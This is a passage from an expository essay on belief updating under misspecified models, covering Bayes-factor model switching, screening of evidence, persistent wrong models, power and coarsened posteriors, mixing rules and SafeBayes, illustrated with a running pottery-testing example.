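3. Switch if the Bayes factor exceeds a threshold α, which is greater than 1. After switching, go back only if it falls below 1/α.

The agent updates her beliefs within both models throughout, but acts on the one in use. As Ba points out, data that were very improbable under the current model cause no switch if they were also very improbable under the rival. The probability of the observed sequence shrinks under both models as the sequence gets longer, and comparing the models cancels this shared effect, so the rule avoids the false alarms it would cause.

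Ba mentions 20 as a threshold that statisticians have recommended for strong evidence. With the spoiled reagent, the reserve passes it after about 87 tests, when the odds for Britain are around 1,600 to 1. If the table is right, the chance of ever switching is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. A threshold of 99 would move the switch to about the 122nd test. The learner in Ortoleva's model switched at the same point because she started with odds of 99 to 1 against the reserve, so choosing α is much like choosing a prior for the reserve. Ba still prefers a threshold as a description of people, arguing that nobody attaches well-defined probabilities to worldviews as different as an Earth-centred and a Sun-centred universe.

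The outcome depends heavily on which rival model the archaeologist considers. Suppose she never considers that the test might be uninformative, and compares her table only with a second one that has a precision of 0.6. The second table fits the data better than the original, which has a precision of 0.7, and she switches after about 66 tests. Her odds for Britain, the wrong origin, then fall from about 270 to 1 to about 15 to 1, but they start climbing again without limit.

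Considering a great many rivals is no solution. After 20 tests there are about a million possible sequences of results. If she had a rival predicting each one, some rival would always have predicted the results perfectly, and it would beat the table by a factor of at least 2,500 even if the table were true. An earlier draft of Ba's paper, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), shows that the true model may not survive if the number of rivals is unlimited. If she considers at most K rivals at once, she can compensate by raising the threshold, α. The chance that any of them ever displaces a true model is at most K/α, so with ten rivals and a threshold of 1,000 it is at most 1%.

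A bookmaker could also exploit abrupt switching. Suppose that the archaeologist is practically certain of Britain but will switch to the reserve model if the next test is negative. She'll pay about $1 for a ticket worth $1 if the pot is British. She'll also sell, for 35 cents, a ticket worth 50 cents if the next test is positive, since she puts the chance of that at 70%. If the test is positive, she pays out 50 cents and is 15 cents down. If it is negative, she keeps the 35 cents but now values the Britain ticket at only 50 cents, so she loses 50 cents by selling it back and is again 15 cents down. She loses 15 cents either way, although each bet looked fair when she made it. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows that a learner who is almost always Bayesian, and only rarely changes models, is exposed to only small sure losses, which are worth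 accepting to be able to leave a model that no longer fits.

### Screening the evidence instead

In *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics*, Ellis and Spiegler (2025) model a researcher who decides whether to use each study before its results come in. She might want to know how class size affects test scores, but can interpret the data only by assuming that schools assigned pupils to classes at random. She knows how the assignment really worked, so she compares the distribution of data she expects with the one she would expect if the assumption were exactly true. If the KL divergence between the two is above a fixed limit, she ignores the study. Otherwise she updates as if the assumption were exactly true.

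Small errors accumulate this way, even though the approach looks responsible because she never uses an assumption she finds implausible. In one of their examples, each experiment measures an effect plus some contamination plus noise. If the true effect is 2 and the experiments she accepts are contaminated by 0.2 on average, she becomes certain that the effect is 2.2. She becomes stricter as she learns, because a given contamination stands out more when she thinks she knows the effect more precisely, but she never becomes strict enough to exclude it altogether. An archaeologist would make the same mistake by accepting any batch of tests whose reagent looks fresh enough and then giving every result its full 3.7 decibans.

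### Wrong models that survive comparison with the truth

Ba mainly asks which wrong models a learner who can switch models might keep forever, even when the rival model is true. A model *persists* against a rival if there is a positive chance that the learner eventually stops switching and stays with that model.

If the learner's choices don't affect the data, a wrong model can't persist against a correct one. The archaeologist's table would lose to a model in which 55% of tests are positive on any clay, and a higher threshold would only delay this. (If the laboratory had swapped its labels, the table would survive, because the results would still fit it.)

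Where choices do affect the data, Ba finds two conditions. The first is accuracy in the long run. The model must have a *self-confirming equilibrium*, a Berk–Nash equilibrium with no remaining divergence, so the learner's forecasts exactly match what she sees. This equilibrium must also be stable enough that someone who used only this model would, with positive probability, end up taking only the equilibrium actions. A model that meets this condition can persist against any rival for at least one prior, whatever the threshold. Otherwise, it is vulnerable even to a slightly different rival, since mixing a little of the truth into each of the model's forecasts improves the fit.

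The second condition is that the learner's prior must put a probability of at least 1/α on the parameter values that support such equilibria. Ba explains this with a task that succeeds half the time. The learner's model allows success rates of 50% and 30%, and the rival allows only 50%. As results come in, the learner's probability on the 30% value falls towards zero, and the Bayes factor approaches 1 divided by the prior probability of the 50% value. With a threshold of 20, a learner who gave the 50% value a prior of 4% ends up with a Bayes factor of 25 and switches, because she had put so much of her prior on a value that turned out wrong. A learner who gave it 5% or more never switches.

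In that example she only exchanges one correct model for a simpler one. But the same penalty can favour a simple wrong model over a complicated correct one, if the wrong model leads to choices whose results it predicts well. A low threshold therefore makes it easier to leave right models as well as wrong ones.

Ba applies the conditions to an artist who chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2. His sales average (effort + talent) × demand, where his talent is 1 and demand is 2. Because effort has a cost, his best choice is 1. Suppose he is sure that his talent is 0. At an effort of 1 he sells an average of 4, concludes that demand is 4, and raises his effort to 2. He then sells an average of 6, concludes that demand is only 3, and goes back to an effort of 1. No single level of demand explains both results, so he will eventually abandon this model for a correct one.

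Suppose instead that he overrates himself and is sure that his talent is 2. Disappointing sales persuade him that demand is low, so he stops making an effort. He then sells 2, which is exactly what he expects with no effort if demand is 1. Nothing he sees counts against his model, so he may keep it even if he compares it with the true one. When he was underconfident, he earned more in half of his moods and was more likely to find out that he was wrong.

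The overconfident worker is in the same position as this artist because her output matched her forecasts exactly. The monopolist isn't, because sales at his high price fell far short of what he expected. A correct rival model would eventually replace the monopolist's but might never replace the worker's, even though her mistake cost her a larger share of her earnings than his did.

A learner may still abandon a model that meets the first condition, depending on where he starts. In another of Ba's examples, someone thinks that a risky task succeeds 50% of the time if he is lucky and 30% if he isn't, and that a safe task succeeds 40% of the time in either case. In fact both succeed half the time. If he believed he was lucky and took the risky task, his forecasts would be perfect. But he starts with even odds on his luck and a very low threshold of 1.1 for switching models. A success on the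 first try would make him more confident that he is lucky, but it also favours the correct rival model by a factor of 1.25, so he switches. A failure makes him think he is unlucky, so he moves to the safe task, where he learns nothing about his luck and succeeds more often than his model predicts. Either way, he ends up with the correct model for good.

### Better explanations that lead to worse choices

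People don't always adopt the model that fits best. They may copy the model of those who do well, or learn one from successful parents. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, study a population in which each generation learns from the previous generation's data, and models that lead to higher payoffs become more common. They then let a few people adopt a broader model and ask whether it spreads.

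In one example, people choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5, and their income equals their effort plus some luck. The tax rate is one sixth on income up to about 5.3 and eleven twelfths on anything above that. The best effort is 4. People who think the rate is flat estimate it at about 21% from the average tax they pay, and choose 5. A few people then adopt a model that allows the rate to rise with income. They learn from people who choose 5, whose income is often close to the point where the rate jumps, so they see it rising steeply there and assume that it does so everywhere. They cut their effort to 3. Their model fits the data better, but they earn less than their neighbours, so the model dies out.

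The monopolist can suffer in the same way. In Fudenberg and Lanzani's version, he allows a slope of at most 10/3, and several mixtures of the two prices are then equilibria. In the one from the earlier example, sellers charge 2 in 35 periods out of 36, and their model's main error is to predict slightly too few sales at this price. Sellers who allow a slightly wider range of demand curves respond by raising the intercept, which makes 10 look like the better price. They then earn 20 per period when they could earn 68. If sellers charged 2 less than about 97% of the time, the steep fall in sales at the high price would matter more. Those using the broader model would then raise the slope and settle on 2, the right price.

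The same small correction to the same mistake can spread or die out, depending on which data people happen to generate. Repairing a model by relaxing one assumption at a time is therefore unreliable. A correction that includes the whole truth is safer. In this setting, a wrong model can persist against such a correction only if people already take the best action or their forecasts already match everything they see.

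Even a losing model can help others if its users try something new, because the results may show that a different action works better. Fudenberg and Lanzani also suggest that closed groups of similar people are more likely to keep a wrong model, since they all act alike and produce little data that could show the model is wrong.

### Data the learner ignores, and caution that grows with misfit

The rules so far assume that the learner looks at all her data. In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, Tristan Gagnon-Bartsch, Matthew Rabin and Joshua Schwartzstein instead study people who attend only to data that are relevant under their current model. As Fudenberg and Lanzani describe the theory, such people may change to a model that includes the truth if their own model is wrong about the probability of an event they think matters to them, but other errors can last forever.

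The archaeologist can miss the misfit without being careless. Her posterior depends only on the lead of positives over negatives. That lead is sufficient under her model, so she might reasonably keep a running tally of it and throw away the rest of the data. After 1,000 tests with the spoiled reagent, the tally is 100. A British pot and a working test would produce the same tally after about 250 tests, so the number looks ordinary. She can see the misfit only if she also wrote down how many tests it took, and under her model she has no reason to do so.

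A learner who does notice the misfit might not know what to replace the model with. Giacomo Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025) describes someone who keeps her models and goes on updating by Bayes' rule, but hedges more as they explain the past less well. A standard way to represent this hedging is to value an action at

−(1/λ) · ln(average of e^(−λ · payoff))

where the average uses the model's probabilities and λ measures the concern. When λ is close to zero, this is the ordinary expected payoff. Suppose the archaeologist is sure of Britain and can buy a ticket worth 1 if the next test is positive. She values it at 0.70 without any concern and at 0.58 if λ is 1. Her value for the opposite ticket also falls, from 0.30 to 0.21. She therefore becomes reluctant to bet either way at the odds she used to accept.

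Her caution limits her losses but doesn't correct her belief about the pot, which still moves towards Britain. It can also keep her from settling on one action. If a cautious action produces results that fit her models well, her concern fades, she returns to the riskier action, and the misfit builds up again. Jin mentions a 2026 result by Fudenberg and Mudekereza that a penalty on complex models can remove these cycles.

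### Long feedback on a familiar mistake

Ignacio Esponda, Emanuel Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel, in *Mental Models and Learning* (2024), tested whether experience corrects *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging new evidence. Participants judged whether a project would succeed. Only 15% of projects succeed, and a test of the project is right 80% of the time. After a positive test, the chance of success is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.17), or 41%, but a person who ignores the base rate says 80%.

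Participants made this judgement over 200 rounds with feedback, which should be enough to expose the mistake. In 200 rounds there are about 58 positive tests, and about 24 of those projects succeed. Someone who expects 80% of them to succeed would expect 46 successes, more than seven standard deviations above 24. Yet the mistake persisted. The group that had to learn from feedback alone ended up closer to the correct answer than the group that the experimenters had also told about the 15% and the 80%.

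Slow updating alone can't explain that difference, because both groups received the same kind of feedback. The three economists conclude that people who were given the numbers formed a wrong idea of how to combine them, felt confident in the answer and paid less attention to the results. On this account, certainty about a model causes the inattention, but that certainty is weaker than the archaeologist's. Fudenberg and Lanzani cite the same team's research as showing that people who see evidence they can't explain make small adjustments, but typically don't arrive at the correct model.

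### Seaweed farmers who didn't measure their pods

Rema Hanna, Sendhil Mullainathan and Joshua Schwartzstein looked for inattention outside the laboratory in *Learning Through Noticing* (2014). They surveyed several hundred Indonesian seaweed farmers, who grow their crop by tying cuttings, called pods, to lines in the sea. The farmers had years of experience and could describe many details of their methods, but more than four in five couldn't say how large their pods were. Trials on the farmers' own plots then showed that pod size affected income and that many farmers were using a poor size.

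Farmers who took part in the trials had seen the different pod sizes growing on their own plots, but they changed what they did only after the researchers gave them a summary that pointed out the relationship between pod size and income.

This is the clearest evidence for inattention. A farmer who gave zero probability to the idea that pod size matters would not have responded to the summary either, since it contained no new kind of data. The farmers were also not just slow to learn from what they had noticed, because the same trials changed their behaviour once somebody had summarised the results. However, the summary came from researchers, so some farmers may have been following what they took to be expert advice.

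### Choosing between two models in the laboratory

Recent experiments give people rival models directly. In *Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026), participants see a signal and estimate the probability of some fact. They know that the computer chose one of two models at random to produce the signal. They also receive the correct Bayesian answer under each model, so they only have to decide how much weight to give each one.

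An example with the pot shows how the possible strategies differ. Suppose the pot is equally likely to be British or Italian, and two descriptions of the test are also equally likely. Under both descriptions, an Italian pot tests positive half the time. A British pot tests positive 90% of the time under the first description and 10% under the second. The test comes back positive.

| what the person does | belief in Britain |
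|---|---|
| uses only the better-fitting model | 64% |
| weights the models by how well they fit (Bayes' rule) | 50% |
| weights the models equally, as before the signal | 40% |
| uses only the worse-fitting model | 17% |

The most common strategy in the experiment was to use only the better-fitting model, as a third of all answers did. Another 18% kept the original weights, and 12% used only the worse-fitting model, apparently mostly by mistake. Only 8% followed Bayes' rule. People were fairly consistent, with more than 40% using the same strategy in all seven tasks. In a further study, Aina and Schneider added a third model whose prediction was the correct Bayesian answer, but picking the best-fitting model was still the most popular choice.

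These participants knew at the start that either model might be true, but many became dogmatic after one signal, which is far too early. The 18% who kept the original weights made the opposite mistake by learning nothing about the models from the signal. Because each task involved a single signal, the results don't show how long people would stay with a model while the misfit grew.

In a 2025 experiment by Musolff and Zimmermann, cited by Aina and Schneider, people relied on a single model more often when the calculations were harder. That fits Ortoleva's suggestion that a learner may use one theory at a time to save effort. People may do better when the surprise is an event nobody had mentioned. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan, Proto and colleagues found that participants who met an unforeseen event generally kept the relative odds of their old hypotheses unchanged, as Wenmackers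 and Romeijn's food inspector did, as long as the new situation retained elements of the old one.

People who adopt the better-fitting model after each signal are also easy to mislead. In the pot example, a negative result fits the other description better, and under that description it too raises the probability of Britain to 64%. Someone who always switches to the better-fitting model will therefore move towards Britain whatever the test shows. A Bayesian can't expect to move in the same direction after every result, because her possible posteriors must average out to her prior. Aina and Schneider gave participants some pairs of models twice, with different signals, and in half of these cases both answers lay on the same side of the prior. Nobody in the experiment had a reason to prefer one answer, so someone trying to push others towards a conclusion would only have to supply a suitable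 model for each possible result.

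## Updating more cautiously within the same model

A learner who can't think of a better model can keep the one she has and change her beliefs less in response to each signal. Several update rules do this, but they lead to very different beliefs.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

The simplest rule raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

posterior ∝ prior · likelihood^η

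where ∝ means "is proportional to". Statisticians call the result a *power posterior* and the general approach *generalised Bayes*. A power of 1 gives ordinary updating, and a learner who uses a power of 0 never learns anything.

In log-odds, the rule multiplies every signal's contribution by η. When η is one half, a positive adds 1.8 decibans for Britain instead of 3.7. A test with a precision of about 0.60 would add the same amount, and someone who trusts the test that little still becomes certain of Britain. After 1,000 tests with the spoiled reagent, her odds are 2.5 × 10¹⁸ to 1 instead of 6 × 10³⁶ to 1. When η is one tenth, she needs 1,000 tests instead of 100 to reach odds of 4,800 to 1.

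For large t, the log-odds are roughly η · t · [D(B) − D(A)] plus the prior term. A fixed power η therefore slows convergence to Berk's limit but does not change the limit. The learner avoids approaching certainty only if the total weight of her evidence stays bounded.

### A power that shrinks as the data accumulate

*Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) uses the power α/(α + n), where n is the number of signals so far and α is a constant the learner chooses. The n signals then count as nα/(α + n) signals, which is always less than α. The table gives the archaeologist's odds for Britain with α = 20, an even prior and positives arriving at exactly their average rate.

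| tests | power | spoiled reagent (55% positive) | working test, British pot (70%) | every test positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 2.3 | 30 | 4,800 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 4.1 | 280 | 1.4 million |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 5.3 | 770 | 16 million |
| limit | 0 | 5.4 | 880 | 23 million |

With the spoiled reagent, her odds for Britain level off at 5.4 to 1 (a probability of 84%), which is what ordinary updating gives after 20 tests. Her forecast for "a" levels off at 0.64.

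Miller and Dunson derive the formula by supposing that the model generated ideal data, which were slightly altered before anyone saw them. The learner therefore conditions on the ideal data's frequencies being close to those of the observed data, not on the two datasets being identical. Close means that the KL divergence between the frequencies is less than R. She doesn't know R, so she gives it an exponential prior with mean 1/α, under which the probability that R exceeds r is e^(−αr).

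In a large sample, the ideal frequencies would be almost exactly those that θ predicts. The likelihood of θ is then the chance that R exceeds D(θ), or e^(−α·D(θ)), and the odds for A approach

e^(α · [D(B) − D(A)]) = e^(20 · 0.085) ≈ 5.4

This is the expression from the proof of Berk's theorem with α in place of t. The power α/(α + n) is an approximation that also works in small samples.

To choose α, the learner decides how much corruption she expects and divides 1 by the corresponding divergence. For frequencies near one half, a shift of ε gives a divergence of about 2ε², so α is about 1/(2ε²). For the pot, a shift from 70% positives to 55% gives a divergence of 0.050, so α = 20, which suits an archaeologist who already expects faults about as large as the spoiled reagent. If she expected a shift of only two percentage points, she would choose an α of about 1,050, and her odds for Britain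 would level off above 10³⁸ to 1.

Miller and Dunson illustrate the method by asking whether a coin is fair or has some other, unknown chance of heads. They choose ε = 0.02, so α = 1,250, and then corrupt a fair coin's results so that 51% are heads. If heads come up at that average rate, ordinary updating from even odds favours fairness until about 24,000 tosses, then favours the alternative, with odds of around two million to one by 100,000. The coarsened probability of fairness levels off at about 96%, but it falls below 1% if 56% of the results are heads, which is well beyond the tolerance. In another example, the data come from two skewed clusters, but the model assumes normally distributed clusters. The ordinary posterior keeps adding clusters as the sample grows, whereas the coarsened one settles on two.

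Those are good uses of the method, because the simple hypothesis is nearly right and the analyst wants to keep it. The archaeologist's pot is a harder case, because her test carries no information and she still ends up 84% sure of Britain. The method also doesn't correct severe misfit in the direction she expects. After a run of positives, her odds reach 23 million to one, but she still gives the next result a 0.7 probability of being positive.

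She would still favour origin A if she measured closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The spoiled test is 0.15 from A by this measure and 0.25 from B. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) connects coarsening to a method that reweights the observations to fit the model better, within a limit on this distance.

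### Mixing the old belief with the new one

In the 1960s, the psychologists Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards described people who move only part of the way to the belief that Bayes' rule recommends:

new belief = (1 − γ) · old belief + γ · Bayesian update

Sebastian Bervoets, Mathieu Faure and Ludovic Renou study this rule in the 2025 version of *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*. Their learner considers finitely many parameter values, and her weight γ shrinks as signals accumulate. The weights must add up to infinity so that she never stops learning, but they must also shrink fast enough for chance fluctuations to die out. Weights of 1/n and 1/√n both meet these conditions.

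The cautious learner's forecasts provably converge, almost surely, to the mixture (weighted average) of the allowed distributions with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, whereas an ordinary Bayesian's forecasts converge to the best single distribution. If one of the allowed distributions is true, both learners' forecasts converge to it.

For the archaeologist, the best mixture puts 62.5% on Britain, because 0.625 · 0.7 + 0.375 · 0.3 = 0.55. Suppose her current belief in Britain is 90%. Bayes' rule would take her to 95.5% after a positive and to 79.4% after a negative. With 55% positives, these average 88.2%, so if she takes only small steps towards them, her belief falls on average. From 30%, the average is 34.5%, so her belief rises on average. At 62.5%, the average equals her current belief, and her forecast matches the actual 55% rate of positives.

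An ordinary Bayesian faces the same averages but updates fully on each signal, so her belief depends on how many more positives than negatives she has seen, and that number keeps growing. A power posterior works the same way with smaller steps. Bervoets and colleagues attribute the contrast with mixing to scale, because a power shrinks the steps in log-odds while mixing shrinks them in probability.

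By the theorem, forecasts can become correct even when the model contains quite serious mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a person wrongly assumes that diet and sleep are independent causes of health. None of her distributions allows the two to be correlated, but averages of them do, so with enough candidates she can learn to forecast correctly. Averaging doesn't help when the truth lies outside all the averages. If every signal is "a", the highest probability the archaeologist can give "a" is 0.7, so she again becomes certain of A.

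She also can't learn from a correct forecast where the pot came from. The 62.5% is only the weight at which 0.7 and 0.3 average to 0.55, and she would reach it whether the pot was British or Italian. If the pot were British and the test were right 60% of the time, an ordinary Bayesian would become certain that it was British, while this learner would stop at 75%.

Mixing reduces the error in the earlier example from Bervoets and colleagues, where a learner reads the true value's most common signal as evidence against it. If that signal appears two thirds of the time, and she expects it 10% of the time under the true value and 90% under the other, mixing leaves 7/24 of her belief on the true value, where Bayes' rule would leave none. If she instead expects it 90% of the time under the true value and 10% under the other, Bayes' rule leads her to the true value, but mixing leaves only 17/24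 of her belief on it. In general, mixing brings her closer to the true value only when Bayes' rule would not have led her to it.

When the parameter values predict different distributions and one of them is true, the mixing learner's belief settles on the true value. If the belief instead ends up anywhere else, including spread over several values, the model is misspecified. Bervoets and colleagues suggest turning this into a test but leave open how to set its error rates.

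The shrinking weights matter for convergence. With a constant weight, the belief can fluctuate around the best mixture forever, although it stays close most of the time if the weight is small. A mild bias towards confirming evidence does limited damage. Suppose 2/3 of signals are "a", the model allows only 3/4 and 1/4 as the probability of "a", and the learner gives "a" signals a third more weight than "b" signals. Her forecast converges to 8/11, or 0.727, which is still closer to the true 2/3 than the Bayesian's 0.75. If she gives "a" signals three times the weight of "b" signals, her forecast converges to 0.75, the same as the Bayesian's.

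### When ordinary updating misses the best-fitting value

In the cases so far, ordinary updating has at least found the best-fitting value. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen show in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that in a large model it can fail to find that value for a long time, and that raising the likelihood to a power below one can then help substantially.

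Their learner fits a curve to points (x, y), considering polynomials of degree 0 to 50 and assuming that the noise around the curve has the same spread everywhere. In fact, each point depends on a fair coin flip. After heads, x is random between −1 and 1, and y is zero plus noise. After tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The best curve is the flat line y = 0, which the model includes and which gets substantial prior probability. The points at (0, 0) lie exactly on this line, so they look easy to fit. Yet with 100 points, the ordinary posterior gives a wiggly curve that predicts badly.

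In their main experiment, the learner has 50 possible inputs, only four of which affect the outcome. Up to about 100 data points, the squared error of her predictions is about three times what the best rule in her model would achieve. She eventually recovers, but with 100 possible inputs she takes much longer. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with infinitely many inputs she never would, though they haven't proved it. When the noise really is the same everywhere, ordinary updating does very well in the same experiments.

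The trouble comes from averaging the forecasts of all the curves that still have some probability. These curves agree near x = 0 and spread out elsewhere, so the averaged forecast is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere. The real data have the same pattern, which no single curve in the model can reproduce. An average of bad curves therefore has a higher log-likelihood than the best curve, and the posterior stays on the bad ones. In one run, the averaged forecast was so far ahead after about 90 points that the learner's own model and prior gave such a lead a probability below e^(−30), or about one in ten trillion.

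Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification *bad* if some mixture of the allowed distributions fits better than any single one. The spoiled reagent is an example, since mixing 0.3 and 0.7 can give 0.55. Bervoets and colleagues want the learner to find that mixture because they aim to forecast well. Grünwald and van Ommen want the best single curve, so they treat the mixture as a distraction.

Their remedy, *SafeBayes*, learns the power from the data.

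1. Take a list of powers from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each power, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the power posterior from the earlier ones.
3. Record the average log-loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the observation) over parameter values drawn from that posterior.
4. Choose the power with the smallest total.

Step 3 takes the log-loss of each curve's forecasts separately and then averages the losses. Ordinary Bayesian methods of choosing a power average the forecasts first and then take the log-loss. This favors the mixtures that cause the problem, and in the experiments it led to powers that were too high.

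With the 100 points, SafeBayes selected a power of about 0.4 and produced a fit close to the flat line. In the main experiment it needed about twice as many points as when the model was right, which is reasonable given that half the points carried almost no information. When the model was right, it did slightly worse than ordinary updating, but in a related experiment with a correct model it did better, because the prior favored effects much larger than the real ones.

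Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they deliberately chose a nasty example. If the easy points are slightly scattered, the same failure occurs on a smaller scale. They also cite Rianne de Heide, who found that SafeBayes clearly beat ordinary updating on Seattle airport temperatures and London air pollution. So the problem also occurs with real data, though two data sets are too few to show how common it is.

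SafeBayes would not help the archaeologist. With the spoiled reagent, A forecasts better on average than any other value she could draw from her posterior. A power of 1 moves her towards A fastest, so SafeBayes would tend to choose that power and leave her certain of Britain.

### Incoherence and the price of caution

The main theoretical objection to these rules is that they can make a learner's probabilities contradict each other. The 2014 version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* notes that a learner who uses a power other than 1 generally gives two observations a joint probability that differs from the product of her successive forecasts.

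Suppose the archaeologist uses a power of one half. Before any tests, she gives two positives in a row a probability of ½ · 0.49 + ½ · 0.09 = 0.29. But she gives the first positive a probability of 0.5 and, after seeing it, gives the second 0.54, and the product of these is only 0.27. A bookmaker who knows her rule can sell her a ticket for 29 cents that pays $1 if both tests are positive. He also buys a ticket from her for 27 cents that pays 54 cents if the first test is positive. If it is, he spends the 54 cents on another ticket from her that pays $1 if the second test is positive. The payouts cancel whatever the results, so he keeps 2 cents.

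The mixing rule has this problem too, and it also makes the order of the evidence matter. With weights of 1/n and an even prior, a positive followed by a negative leaves her belief in Britain at 60%, while the reverse order leaves it at 40%. The power that SafeBayes chooses can also depend on the order of the data, even when that order means nothing. In the *Supplementary material* to their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen call this a major disadvantage.

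Miller and Dunson reply that their method is valid Bayesian inference from limited information. The learner uses ordinary conditional probability, but conditions on the data being approximately right. This is a good defence of a single analysis of a finished data set, but a weaker one for someone who reports her belief as the tests come in, because the event she conditions on changes each time. Each positive result has half its usual weight after 20 tests and a sixth after 100, so she can't use her previous posterior as the prior for the next test.

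Grünwald and van Ommen instead reply that if the power is small enough, the power posterior is identical to the ordinary posterior in a reweighted model that contains the true distribution, so the usual convergence theorems apply. Nobody can write this model down in advance, because its definition depends on the true distribution, but in the archaeologist's case it is simple. The largest power that works is about 0.24, and with it she updates like someone who thinks the test has a precision of 0.55, so she still ends up certain of Britain.

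Coherence doesn't prevent bad bets when the model is wrong. An ordinary Bayesian archaeologist is coherent, but after a few hundred tests she'll pay 70 cents for tickets that are worth 55 cents on average. Someone who uses the mixing rule eventually pays the right price for these tickets, but she can still overpay for bets on pairs of tests. From a belief of 62.5%, she values a ticket on two positives at 34 cents, when it is worth about 30.

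Cautious updating also wastes evidence when the model is right. With a British pot and a working test, ordinary updating reaches odds of 100 to 1 after about 14 tests. Raising the likelihood to the power of one half increases this to 27 tests. The coarsened posterior with α = 20 takes 43 and never gets past 880 to 1. Miller and Dunson name this as the main disadvantage of their method. The mixing rule can be far slower. With weights of 1/n, the archaeologist would typically be only about 90% sure that the pot is British after a million tests. Weights of 1/√n are much faster, but Bervoets and colleagues' theorem guarantees the same limit for both, so it is no basis for choosing between them.

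Some failures remain whatever power is used. Grünwald and van Ommen mention priors that put too little weight near the best-fitting distribution, and questions for which the likelihood measures the wrong thing. For example, someone who wants to minimise absolute error should replace the log-likelihood with that error, which gives a *Gibbs posterior*. SafeBayes has been proved to work only under restrictive conditions, including a fixed limit on how much more probable one parameter value can make an observation than another. Grünwald and van Ommen write that relying on it elsewhere "requires a leap of faith." Anyone who only needs forecasts with a low log-loss, for data compression say, can keep using ordinary updating even in their example.

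Grünwald and van Ommen recommend that anyone who wants to understand the data treat a learned power well below 1 as a warning that the model needs revising. A power near 1 is weaker evidence that the model is sound, since SafeBayes would tend to choose 1 for the archaeologist too.
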